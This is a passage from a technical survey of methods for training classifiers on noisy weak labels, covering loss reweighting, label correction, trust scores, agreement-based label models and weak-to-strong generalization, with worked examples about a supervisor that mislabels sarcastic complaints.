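Meta-Weight-Net (Shu and colleagues, 2019) replaces the separate weights with a small network that computes an example's weight from its loss. The network learns from the gold set through the same kind of trial step. In *Meta Label Correction for Noisy Label Learning*, Zheng, Awadallah and Dumais (2021) object that it can't distinguish between examples with the same loss.

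Meta-Weight-Net weights each example by its loss, so it can remove errors to which the student assigns a low probability, but not errors the student has already learned from the supervisor. This is a serious problem with supervisor C. If the student gives a sarcastic complaint a 10 per cent chance of being a complaint, C's wrong label "not a complaint" has a loss of −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. A thank-you note that C labelled correctly, and that the student classifies with the same confidence, has the same loss, so any function of the loss gives both examples the same weight.

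Meta Label Correction, Zheng and colleagues' method, changes the label instead of its weight. A correction network takes the student's features for an input together with the weak label, and returns a probability for every class. The student trains on these probabilities. After several steps (five in most experiments), the gold loss shows whether the corrected labels helped, and its gradient is used to adjust the correction network. The network can learn that "not a complaint" on a sarcastic message usually means "complaint". A cluster's matrix also gives class probabilities, through Bayes' rule, but the correction network computes them for each input and doesn't require choosing clusters.

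### Comparisons with Gold Loss Correction

Hendrycks and colleagues tested learned reweighting alongside their own single-matrix method. The table gives the area under the error curve in per cent, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Learned reweighting | Gold Loss Correction |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 15.4 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.3 | 6.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.0 | 30.2 |

The gaps are very large, but the test favours the matrix because the noise was class-level. The inventors of the matrix method also ran the comparison. Corruption ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, which helps the matrix too. If the noise relabels every truck as an automobile and every automobile as some other class, no correct label is left for reweighting to favour. A matrix can still reverse the relabelling, because a consistently wrong label is as informative as a right one.

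Zheng and colleagues compared their own method with Meta-Weight-Net and Gold Loss Correction. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, averaged over two kinds of class-level noise at ten strengths for every dataset except Clothing1M.

| Dataset | Gold labels | Meta-Weight-Net | Gold Loss Correction | Meta Label Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 65.1 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,000 | 40.0 | 50.5 | 53.7 |
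| AG News | 400 | 75.9 | 83.9 | 85.3 |
| Yelp reviews | 500 | 51.3 | 60.1 | 62.6 |
| Amazon reviews | 500 | 49.5 | 60.3 | 61.2 |
| Yahoo questions | 1,000 | 60.2 | 68.0 | 73.7 |
| Clothing1M | 50,000 | 73.7 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

On artificial noise, reweighting by loss again did much worse than the matrix, this time in a test run by people who had developed neither method. On the real errors in Clothing1M, the difference disappeared. This may be because real errors vary within a class, which would hurt the matrix. It could also be because the averages for artificial noise include settings where most labels are wrong, and Zheng and colleagues found that Meta-Weight-Net got much worse as the noise rose.

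Meta Label Correction did best on all seven datasets. Its lead over Gold Loss Correction was only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10 but 5.7 on Yahoo questions. A single matrix is the right model for the artificial noise, so input-dependent correction can't explain those gains. They may arise because the gold loss keeps adjusting the correction while the student trains, whereas Gold Loss Correction estimates its matrix once. The 2-point gain on Clothing1M is the only figure here measured on real labeling errors, and it was reported by the method's inventors.

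### Trust functions

When the supervisor is a neural network, its internal state may show that a label is doubtful even if the label itself does not. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) uses this internal state in a four-step method for choosing a stronger student's training data.

1. Let the supervisor answer a set of questions with gold labels, and mark each answer right or wrong.
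2. For each answer, save the supervisor's last hidden state, the vector in its final layer after it has produced the last word of the answer.
3. Train a small network to predict from this vector whether the answer is right. Its output is a trust score between 0 and 1.
4. Score the weak labels in the pool and train the student only on those with the highest scores.

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The scores' average AUC was 0.92 for multiple-choice questions about world knowledge and 0.91 for chess puzzles, both with a Qwen3 supervisor of 0.6 billion parameters, and between 0.81 and 0.84 for mathematics.

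The table shows the students' accuracy in per cent. In each row, the three kinds of training used the same number of examples. "Unfiltered" means weak labels chosen without a trust score.

| Task | Supervisor → student | Untrained | Unfiltered weak labels | Top-scored weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| World knowledge | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
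| Competition maths | Qwen3 1.7B → 4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| MATH problems | Gemma3 1B → Llama3.1 8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2 1B → 13B | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3 0.6B → 14B | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Uzunoğlu and colleagues summarise such results as recovery, the share of the gain from gold training that a method achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy with the method} - \text{accuracy untrained}}{\text{accuracy with gold labels} - \text{accuracy untrained}}$$

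Filtering recovered 93 to 114 per cent on world knowledge and 89 to 93 per cent on mathematics. In chess it recovered 98 to 110 per cent for Qwen3 students, but only 76 and 78 per cent for the two larger OLMo2 students. The benefit is clearest in the Gemma row, where training on unfiltered labels left the student worse than not training it at all, while training on the top-scored labels brought it close to gold-label performance.

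Labels better than gold ones are rare, so recovery above 100 per cent needs another explanation. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues replaced the weak labels on the selected chess puzzles with the reference moves, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 43.6, still well above the 39.9 it reached with gold labels on an ordinary sample. The filter had therefore chosen puzzles that were good to train on, regardless of where their labels came from. The result of comparing a filter with gold training thus reflects both the benefit of judging labels correctly and the benefit of choosing useful examples.

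The world-knowledge figures may also be too high. The AUC of 0.92 is an average over five question sets, and on three of them (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA) it was 0.997 or higher, which is surprising for a small network judging when such a weak model is right. The labelled examples came from the training set of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark. That training set has about 100,000 questions collected from older question sets, including ARC and OpenBookQA, so the trust function had probably learned from gold labels for some of the questions it later scored. The AUCs of 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA are likely to be a better guide to new questions. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead attribute the high average to the size of the MMLU set, noting that functions trained within each question set averaged only 0.82.

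Trust functions perform better when trained on more labelled data. On chess, a trust function had an AUC of 0.76 when trained on 100 labelled puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. A project with 1,000 gold labels should therefore expect an AUC of about 0.84, not the headline figures. The argument for trust functions is that the labelled set doesn't have to be small, because it can come from another source where gold labels are plentiful. Functions trained on one set of maths problems worked on harder ones.

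That only helps if the other source has the same format. A trust function trained on chess puzzles had an AUC of 0.556 on multiple-choice questions, hardly better than guessing. A company with 1,000 checked customer messages could look for a large public dataset of labelled complaints, but a trust function trained on it might not transfer if the task had a different format. Like InfEmbed, trust functions need access to the supervisor's internals.

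### Scoring the student's knowledge

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, score the student where a trust function scores the supervisor. The student learns, from a separate set of questions with gold labels, to predict the probability that it can answer a question correctly. They call this P(IK), for "I know". If P(IK) is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions in the same batch. The adjusted label is

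$$0.9\,\tilde{y} + 0.1 \sum_j a_j\,y_j$$

where the a_j are similarity weights that add up to one, and y_j is the student's own answer if it knows question j and the weak label if it doesn't.

With a 1.8-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, accuracy rose from 88.1 to 90.6 per cent on SciQ, from 80.9 to 83.4 on BoolQ and from 81.4 to 83.9 on CosmosQA. Training on gold labels gave 93.4, 89.9 and 89.7. The method beat the best competing training loss by a point or less, and on BoolQ by almost nothing. Removing P(IK), so that every weak label got the neighbour adjustment, lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.5 points, so much of the gain comes from choosing when to ignore the supervisor's labels.

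This approach is attractive for supervisor C because a student that understands sarcasm would replace C's labels on sarcastic messages with its own, without anyone collecting gold labels for them. It fails if the student is confidently wrong about those messages. The scores also transfer unevenly. When Lang and colleagues trained P(IK) on science questions from ARC, its AUC was 0.89 on SciQ, which also covers science, and about 0.79 on the two reading-comprehension sets. It was 0.64 on Winogrande, a commonsense test, and 0.48 on GSM8K's maths word problems, which is no better than chance. Lang and colleagues call this decent generalisation, which is fair for the easier sets but not for the maths problems.

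### When a filter removes a whole region

If trust scores were perfect, nobody would need to find slices. In a pool of 100,000 messages, a perfect filter would remove C's 10,000 mistakes and keep its 90,000 correct labels. Only 1,000 of the 10,000 sarcastic complaints would remain, but all of them would be labeled "complaint". A student that called sarcastic complaints "not a complaint" would then disagree with 1,000 training labels, while the correct student would disagree with none. Training would now favor the correct student instead of the worse one, even though nobody had noticed that sarcasm was the problem.

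Real filters are less precise and usually keep far fewer labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also describe a method that uses a small gold set to set the cut-off, keeping as many labels as possible while an upper confidence bound on their error rate stays below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10 per cent, the method kept 16.1 per cent of the pool. It controls the average error rate of the labels it keeps, but not which kinds of input they belong to. C is wrong on most sarcastic complaints, so a trust function may well learn to distrust all its labels there, including the 1,000 correct ones.

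The student then sees plain complaints and thank-you notes but no sarcastic complaints. Every message in its training data that reads like praise is correctly labeled "not a complaint", so it could easily conclude that such messages are never complaints. A strong student may already know otherwise from its earlier training, in which case dropping the region is much better than training on C's labels. But if it doesn't, a training set with no wrong labels would teach it the same mistake that C makes.

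The chess experiments offer some indirect evidence. The puzzles come with difficulty ratings, and the trust function for the Qwen3 supervisor selected noticeably easier ones than random or confidence-based selection did. To measure the effect, Uzunoğlu and colleagues drew random weak labels with the same mix of difficulties as the selected puzzles. Compared with an ordinary random sample, these labels raised the scores of the two smaller students by almost 3 points but lowered those of the 8- and 14-billion-parameter students by 1.0 and 2.2 points. So the loss of hard puzzles seems to have hurt the larger students a little, and cleaner labels more than made up for it. These are averages over all test puzzles, which could hide a larger loss on the hard ones. Uzunoğlu and colleagues raise the related worry that filtering might suppress particular demographic or ideological viewpoints.

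Someone who filters can check for this by clustering the pool and computing the share of each cluster that the filter keeps. A cluster that loses nearly all its labels needs attention, even if the remaining labels have a high average trust score. Adding the gold set to the training data, as Ren and colleagues do, would give the student at least the 100 gold sarcastic complaints. With two classes, one can also flip labels with very low scores instead of dropping them, because if a label has a 10 per cent chance of being right, the other label has a 90 per cent chance.

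With many classes, the labels can't be reversed, so the region's inputs need new ones. These could come from the student's own answers, from a correction network (as in Meta Label Correction), or from a cluster's noise matrix, which shows which classes the supervisor confuses in that region.

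## The case for local agreement among several supervisors

Regional matrices and trust scores both need gold labels from the inputs where the supervisor fails, and a small gold set may contain few such inputs. Extra weak labels are much cheaper. A company can run another rule or model over all 100,000 messages, and wherever two supervisors disagree on a two-class task, one of them is wrong. If the supervisors have different weaknesses, how often they agree within a region can show how far to trust each of them there.

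Programmatic weak supervision is the established form of this idea. Its users write several labelling functions, which are rules, small models or database lookups that each vote for a class or abstain. For the customer messages, one function might vote "complaint" if the message contains the word "refund", a second might be a small language model, and a third might use the customer's star rating. A label model then estimates each function's accuracy from the votes alone and combines the votes into class probabilities for each input. Snorkel is a widely used example.

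### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Let the two classes be +1 and −1, y the true class and λ_i the vote of function i. The function's accuracy parameter a_i is the average of λ_i y, so it is 1 for a function that is always right, 0 for one that is right half the time and −1 for one that is always wrong. A function that is right 90 per cent of the time has an a_i of 0.8.

Without gold labels nobody can observe λ_i y, but the product of two votes needs no gold labels. Since y² = 1, that product equals (λ_i y)(λ_j y). If the functions err independently and are equally accurate on both classes, the average of the product is

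$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda_i\lambda_j] = a_i\,a_j$$

Three functions give three such equations for three unknowns, and solving them gives the triplet formula:

$$|a_1| = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;\mathbb{E}[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{\mathbb{E}[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}}$$

Suppose the average products are 0.48 for functions 1 and 2, 0.40 for 1 and 3, and 0.30 for 2 and 3, so the pairs agree on 74, 70 and 65 per cent of inputs. Then |a₁| is √(0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30) = 0.8, and dividing the first two products by 0.8 gives |a₂| = 0.6 and |a₃| = 0.5. If all three functions do better than chance, they are right on 90, 80 and 75 per cent of inputs.

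The label model uses these accuracies to weigh the votes. A vote from function 1 multiplies the odds of its class by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and votes from functions 2 and 3 multiply them by 4 and 3. If the classes are equally common, and function 1 votes "complaint" while the other two vote against it, the odds of a complaint are 9 to 12, or a 43 per cent chance. If function 3 abstains, the chance rises to 69 per cent.

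### Why one accuracy per function is too coarse

Most label models give each function a single accuracy for the whole dataset, which has the same weakness as a global noise matrix. Suppose each of three functions is right on 95 per cent of inputs in an easy region with four fifths of the pool, and on 70 per cent in a hard region with the rest. Each is right on 90 per cent overall. If all three vote the same way on a hard input, a label model that uses the overall figure calculates the odds that they are right as 729 to 1 (9³), when the true odds are about 13 to 1.

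Pooling the regions also distorts the estimates. Functions that are all weaker in the same region do not err independently across the pool, so they agree more often than the formula assumes. The average product of two such functions is 0.8 × 0.9² + 0.2 × 0.4² = 0.68, which gives an accuracy parameter of 0.82 instead of 0.80. The distortion is small here but grows as the functions get weaker in the hard region.

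### Extending votes and estimating accuracy locally

Labelling functions often abstain, which leaves many inputs with few votes or none. *Train and You'll Miss It* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with a method called Epoxy, which embeds every input with a pretrained model. When a function abstains on an input, Epoxy copies the function's vote from other inputs within a chosen radius. A wider radius covers more inputs, but more of the copied votes are wrong.

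Across six text and video tasks, Epoxy scored an average of 4.1 points higher than the same label model without extended votes. It trained in half a second and came within 0.7 points of deep networks that took about an hour and a half to train on the original weak labels. When Chen and colleagues trained deep networks on Epoxy's labels instead, the networks did better in all nine comparisons, although seven of the gains were below 2 points.

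*Shoring Up the Foundations* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduces Liger, a four-step method that builds on Epoxy and also estimates accuracy region by region.

1. Extend each function's votes to nearby inputs.
2. Split the embedding space into s parts with k-means.
3. In each part, apply the triplet formula to that part's inputs alone, and average the result over all pairs of other functions.
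4. Combine the votes on an input using the accuracies and class shares of the part it falls in.

The table shows how much each component contributes. Scores are accuracy in per cent for Spam and Weather, and F1 (which balances missed cases against false alarms) for the rest.

| Task | Plain label model | Parts only | Extension only | Both | Parts used with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam comments | 83.6 | 92.0 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 2 |
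| Weather tweets | 78.0 | 94.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 3 |
| Spouses in news text | 47.0 | 49.3 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 6 |
| Basketball videos | 27.9 | 21.9 | 69.6 | 69.6 | 2 |
| TV commercials | 88.4 | 91.4 | 92.3 | 93.5 | 3 |
| Tennis rallies | 82.0 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 1 |

Liger beat the plain label model by 14.1 points on average, but most of that came from using embeddings to extend votes. Extending votes alone added 13.1 points, and estimating accuracy by region alone added 3.8 (the paper's discussion swaps the two figures). Once the votes had been extended, the regional estimates added only 1.1 points. Some of these gains rest on very few inputs. The Weather test set has 50 tweets, so its rise from 96 to 98 per cent is one more tweet labelled correctly. The experiments therefore support extending votes much more strongly than estimating accuracy by region.

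Chen and colleagues also used hand-labelled development sets of 50 to 9,479 examples to set Liger's radii, number of parts and the class shares of each part. On four of the six tasks, a linear classifier trained on those hand labels alone scored within a point of one also trained on Liger's labels.

### More parts, fewer inputs in each

Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the label model's expected error that explains how to choose the number of parts. Without extended votes, the error has a component that no label model could remove, plus a bias and a variance that satisfy

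$$\text{bias} \le 2d\,(K_y + mK_\lambda + mK_{\lambda,0}), \qquad \text{variance} \le \frac{ms}{n}\,A$$

Here d is the average diameter of a part, m is the number of functions and n is the number of unlabelled inputs. The three K terms measure how quickly the class probabilities, the functions' accuracies and their abstention rates change with distance in the embedding space. A depends on how often the functions vote and agree. Splitting the space more finely reduces d and therefore the bias, but doubling s doubles the bound on the variance.

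An experiment on 2,000 artificial inputs, drawn from two distributions with different accuracies, confirmed the trade-off. The error was lowest with two parts. With one part the model treated the two distributions as one, and with four or eight it had too few inputs in each part.

The triplet formula divides by the average product of each pair of supervisors' votes. If the lowest of these averages falls from 0.3 to 0.15, the bound on the variance rises about sixtyfold. Local agreement is therefore least precise where the supervisors are close to guessing.

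### Functions with scores and quality guides

A function that returns a score can also vary in reliability with the input. *Data Programming using Continuous and Quality-Guided Labeling Functions* (Chatterjee, Ramakrishnan and Sarawagi, 2019) presents CAGE, a label model for such functions. A rule that looks for "married" between two names misses "wed", but a scored version can return how similar the two words are.

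CAGE assumes that a function's scores average q when its class is correct and 1 − q when it isn't, and follow a beta distribution in both cases. If the spread parameter π is the same for both classes, a score s multiplies the odds of the function's class by

$$\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{(2q-1)\pi}$$

When q is 0.85 and π is 2, a score of 0.9 multiplies the odds by 22, while a score of 0.6 multiplies them by only 1.8. The score therefore acts as a trust score for each input, although q is the same for the whole dataset.

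In CAGE, the person who writes a function also guesses how often its votes are right, and training penalises estimates that stray from the guess. Chatterjee and colleagues show that without some such constraint, training can end at either 100 per cent accuracy or 0, even when every function is perfect, because the votes fit equally well if the model swaps the two classes. A guess of 0.9 for every function, whatever its true accuracy, was enough to stabilise training. CAGE reached an F1 of 0.58 on the spouse task, against 0.41 for Snorkel, and 0.54 on text-message spam, against 0.34. The guesses apply to the whole dataset, so they can't correct a function that is accurate overall but wrong in one region.

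### Neighbourhood consensus

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) applies local agreement to AI judges. It trains a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain of reasoning, on questions about how switching off one gene affects another. The weak supervisors are a language model that judges each step under three different prompts, and smaller models that try to finish the reasoning from that step. Their majority vote gives the label.

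The method computes two consensus scores for every step. If a share v of the supervisors calls the step correct, its self-consensus is 1 − v(1 − v), which is 1 when they all agree and 0.75 when they split evenly. A step's neighbourhood consensus is the average self-consensus of the 20 most similar steps. Chan and colleagues sort the labels into four groups by whether each score is high or low, then choose training examples that balance the groups.

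With 100,000 examples chosen in this way, the reward model picked answers with an F1 of about 64.5 per cent on a cell type absent from its training data, compared with 64.0 when trained on all 351,000. When a different model wrote the candidate answers, training on the full set gave 70.6, compared with 68.4 and 69.7 for two versions of the selection. The method needs much less training data, but these results don't show that it identifies incorrect labels.

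Neighbourhood consensus, like the neighbour agreement that Thapaliya and colleagues use, is misleadingly high where the supervisors share a mistake. That is a realistic danger here, because every supervisor came from the same family of models and three were the same model with different prompts. The judges also saw the correct final answer, which should prevent some shared errors but isn't available for most weakly labelled pools.

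### Errors that every supervisor shares

The main objection to agreement applies to every method in this section that relies on it. Suppose that in one region the three functions from the worked example are right on 10, 20 and 25 per cent of inputs instead of 90, 80 and 75. Their accuracy parameters become −0.8, −0.6 and −0.5, and the pairwise products are

$$(-0.8)(-0.6)=0.48, \qquad (-0.8)(-0.5)=0.40, \qquad (-0.6)(-0.5)=0.30$$

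The triplet formula still gives 0.8 for function 1, although the true value is −0.8. Liger's local version gives the same value because it assumes that every function does better than chance in every part. Supervisor C violates that assumption on sarcastic complaints, where it is right 10 per cent of the time.

No other statistic of the votes would help. If a share p of the region's messages are complaints, the probability of seeing votes v₁, v₂ and v₃ is

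$$p\prod_{i}\frac{1+v_i a_i}{2} + (1-p)\prod_{i}\frac{1-v_i a_i}{2}$$

Changing the sign of every a_i and replacing p with 1 − p swaps the two terms and leaves the sum unchanged. A region with 30 per cent complaints and good supervisors therefore produces the same distribution of votes as one with 70 per cent complaints and inverted supervisors. Adding another supervisor with the same blind spot does not help tell the two regions apart.

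The label model would also be very confident in its mistake. When all three functions vote "not a complaint" and the model assumes the classes are equally common, it puts the odds against a complaint at 108 to 1 (9 × 4 × 3). In the inverted region, the true odds are 108 to 1 in favour of a complaint.

If only function 1 is inverted, its products with the other two turn negative. This reveals a conflict, but the votes would look the same if function 1 were right and the other two were inverted. Liger takes absolute values in the triplet formula, so it ignores the signs.

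How often this matters depends on how different the supervisors are. A keyword rule and a star rating probably fail on different messages. Language models may fail on the same ones, since Ye and colleagues found similar patterns of confusion in three of them. If three models each had supervisor C's error rates and made mistakes independently of one another both inside and outside the sarcastic region, they would agree so often that the global formula would rate each 98 per cent accurate, when the true figure is 90 per cent.

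### What a few gold labels add

In *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025) estimate each function's error rate from 100 random gold labels, then consider every assignment of labels that fits those rates within a margin of error. For any group of inputs, the smallest and largest shares of a class among these assignments form a confidence interval. If the true error rates fall within the margins, the intervals hold for all groups at once, so users can look for suspicious groups after seeing the data.

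They also prove that two functions' error rates differ by at most the share of inputs on which the functions disagree. This does not limit the error rates themselves, so two functions that always agree could both always be wrong.

In tests on a dataset of animals, intervals based on standard errors contained the true shares every time, but they can be wide for small groups. Suppose a single supervisor is known to be wrong on 10 per cent of 100,000 messages. If it labels a group of 50,000 "not a complaint", at most 20 per cent of the group can be complaints. But all 10,000 errors could fall inside a group of 10,000, so the interval for that group runs from 0 to 100 per cent. That interval is valid for the sarcastic region, but it is too wide to help correct the labels.

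Function 1 is right either 90 or 10 per cent of the time in the region, and the majority result on five random gold labels from inside it identifies which with more than 99 per cent probability. Five labels would be far too few to estimate its accuracy from scratch, with a standard error of about 13 points, but here they only have to determine whether its accuracy is above or below 50 per cent, because the agreement rates already show how far from 50 per cent it is.

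The class share p can also give the sign of a_i, because a function's average vote in a region equals (2p − 1)a_i. If gold labels show that 70 per cent of the region's messages are complaints, function 1's average vote should be 0.32 if it is accurate and −0.32 if it is inverted. Liger already estimates class shares from gold labels, so this check would need nothing extra, but it fails when the classes are equally common.

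Both checks assume that the supervisors are inverted throughout the region. Suppose a part contains equal numbers of sarcastic complaints and thank-you notes, and three functions are each right on 10 per cent of the complaints and all of the notes. The average product of two functions' votes is then 0.82, and the formula gives each function an accuracy of 95 per cent. Each is right on only 55 per cent, so checking against five gold labels would select either sign almost at random, and neither sign would give the right accuracy.

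## The case for leaving the errors to the student

Noise matrices, trust scores and votes all change the training labels, or how much each one counts. A capable student may make much of this work unnecessary, because it often ends up more accurate than the supervisor that labelled its data, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiment, for example, the network trained without label correction was far more accurate than the weak classifier that labelled its images.

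The argument is strongest for large pretrained models. A language model trained on much of the internet has probably already processed many sarcastic complaints. It doesn't need the weak labels to learn what sarcasm is, only to learn that the task is finding complaints, and mostly correct labels can be enough for that. Leaving the labels alone also avoids replacing correct labels with wrong ones, as Thapaliya and colleagues' relabelling sometimes did.

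### How much students repair

The experiments that made the effect widely known came from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small language models on gold labels, had them label new data, and trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. They also trained each larger model on gold labels to measure its ceiling. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered:

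$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

EleutherAI's *weak to strong* explains that a student has a PGR of 1 if it performs as well as it would with gold labels, and a PGR of 0 if it imitates its supervisor perfectly, flaws included.

Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different amounts. On 22 language tasks, students recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors and more than 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10 per cent. Of the three kinds of task, reward modelling is the closest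 to an AI judge's work.

These are averages over all test inputs, so they don't show which errors the students repaired. Suppose a supervisor is 90 per cent accurate, and half of its mistakes are scattered while the other half fall on sarcastic complaints. A student that repairs every scattered mistake and copies all the others reaches 95 per cent. If its ceiling is 100 per cent, its PGR is 0.5, which looks like a good result although it has corrected none of the errors on sarcastic complaints.

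### Trusting the student's own answers

Burns and colleagues also found a cheap way to increase the repairs. They added a confidence loss, which trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and its own current answer:

$$(1-\alpha)\,\tilde{y} + \alpha\,\hat{y}$$

Here ŷ is the student's current answer, either 1 or 0, and α rises to 0.75 for the largest students. If supervisor C labels a sarcastic complaint "not a complaint" and one of these students disagrees, the training target is 0.75, so the student keeps its answer. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. It gave little or no help when the student was not much larger than the supervisor.

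The method needs an estimate of how common each class is to set the cut-off for ŷ, so that the right share of each batch counts as positive. Burns and colleagues used one half for the language tasks, which had balanced classes. For other tasks, they suggest estimating the share from the weak labels. Supervisor C's labels would put the share of complaints at 30 per cent instead of the true 40, so a gold set is a better source.

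A second simple measure is to stop training early. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment, as judged by gold labels, improved PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks and 5 on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because they were modelling a future in which nobody can provide gold labels. A project with a gold set can legitimately do this if it holds out some gold labels for the purpose. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the same advice, based on theoretical bounds on the student's error that favour limited training on weak labels.

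Filtering labels by the supervisor's confidence added little. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5 to 20 per cent of labels about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were around 60 per cent accurate, but not at 70 to 80 per cent. Trust functions did better in separate tests, but they learn from gold labels and not only from the supervisor's confidence.

### Errors that students copy

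The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if they shared some errors. Larger students copied fewer mistakes, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

To find out which errors students copy, Burns and colleagues built artificial supervisors. In one experiment, the student was a linear classifier on a language model's internal features, and each supervisor was a linear classifier on a subset of those features. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it hardly improved on them. When the errors were random instead, at the same overall accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. A third set of labels combined both kinds of error by randomly flipping some answers from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student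 ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Another experiment gave every artificial supervisor the same error rate but varied which inputs it mislabeled, for instance the longest ones. Students learned to reproduce the errors on long inputs much faster than those of a real weak model. With random errors, students often improved throughout training. In the most extreme test, the researchers wrote the weak label into the input, so that the student could simply copy it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 without the confidence loss, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with it.

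### Repair by neighbours

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain both outcomes with a property called expansion. They assume that the student is robust, meaning that it usually gives the same answer to an input and its neighbours, such as paraphrases of a text or nearby points in an embedding. If a mislabelled input has many correctly labelled neighbours, the student can copy the wrong label only by getting some of those neighbours wrong too or by treating similar inputs differently, so the right answer is easier to learn.

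Take all inputs of one true class that have a weak label, and split them into those that the supervisor labelled correctly (G) and those that it got wrong (B). The class has (c, q)-expansion if every subset U of G that contains more than a share q of G satisfies

$$P\big(\mathcal{N}(U)\mid B\big) > c\,P(U\mid G)$$

where N(U) is the set of all neighbours of U. With c near 1, any large group of correctly labelled inputs touches a similar share of the mislabelled ones. The theorem only needs this for subsets that the student could actually produce. Write α for the supervisor's error rate on the class, and ρ for the share of inputs to which the student gives a different answer from at least one neighbour. The student's true error is then at most

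$$\text{err}(\text{student}, \text{weak labels}) + \alpha\left(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\right) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,\rho$$

provided that α is below one half, q is not too large, and the student does not disagree with the weak labels too often. If c is 0, the first two terms say only that the student's error can't exceed its disagreement with the supervisor plus the supervisor's own error, which is always true. The larger c is, the more the bound improves on that.

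### A scattered error and a block of errors

Suppose 1,000 complaints are ordered so that similar ones are next to each other, and the supervisor mislabels 100 of them. A simple student gives each complaint the majority label among that complaint and the four on each side.

If the supervisor mislabels every tenth complaint, no group of nine contains more than one wrong label, and the student gets all 1,000 right. If the supervisor mislabels complaints 501 to 600, the student gets exactly those 100 wrong. Complaint 501 is at the edge of the block, but its group still has five wrong labels (501 to 505) and four correct ones.

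The change between the two outcomes is abrupt. The student corrects all 100 errors if they fall in 25 separate runs of four, but none if they fall in 20 separate runs of five. With runs of five, the group of nine around each mislabelled complaint contains its whole run, and five out of nine is a majority. A run therefore remains uncorrected if it fills more than half of the neighbourhood over which the student averages. More data of the same kind would not help, because if the run and the neighbourhood both contained ten times as many complaints, the run would still fill the same share.

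The expansion theory leads to the same conclusion. With q at one half, c is about 0.87 when every tenth complaint is mislabelled. When the errors form a block, c is 0, because 892 of the 900 correctly labelled complaints have no mislabelled neighbour. A student that answers everything correctly disagrees with the weak labels on 10 per cent of the complaints, so the bound on its error is 7 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. The guarantee is loose, since the student's real error is zero, but in the first case the bound is below the supervisor's 10 per cent error.

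Expansion also varies in real data. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan labelled film reviews positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and left the rest unlabelled. The student was a linear classifier on sentence embeddings. For negative reviews, c was 0.85, and the error fell from 11 per cent in the weak labels to 4 per cent in the student. For positive reviews, c was 0.50, and the error rose from 33 to 35 per cent. These are the student's worst results in five runs. The results for both classes fit the theory, but two classes are too few to establish a relationship.

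The student can also learn from labelled neighbours how to classify inputs that have no labels. On reviews the rule left unlabelled, the student was wrong on 16 per cent of the negative ones and 29 per cent of the positive ones, far better than guessing. Dropping a region of bad labels may therefore do little harm if enough of its inputs resemble correctly labelled ones elsewhere.

These experiments suggest that a student is least likely to repair errors that form coherent slices, though they did not test this on natural slices. Inputs in a slice tend to have mislabelled neighbours, and inputs outside the slice may also push the student toward the wrong label. For example, the nearest neighbours of C's sarcastic complaints may be sincere thank-you notes, whose correct label is "not a complaint". But this depends on which inputs the student represents as similar, and a student that separates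 sarcasm cleanly from praise may already be able to identify which of the two is a complaint.

### Inputs with both an easy and a hard clue

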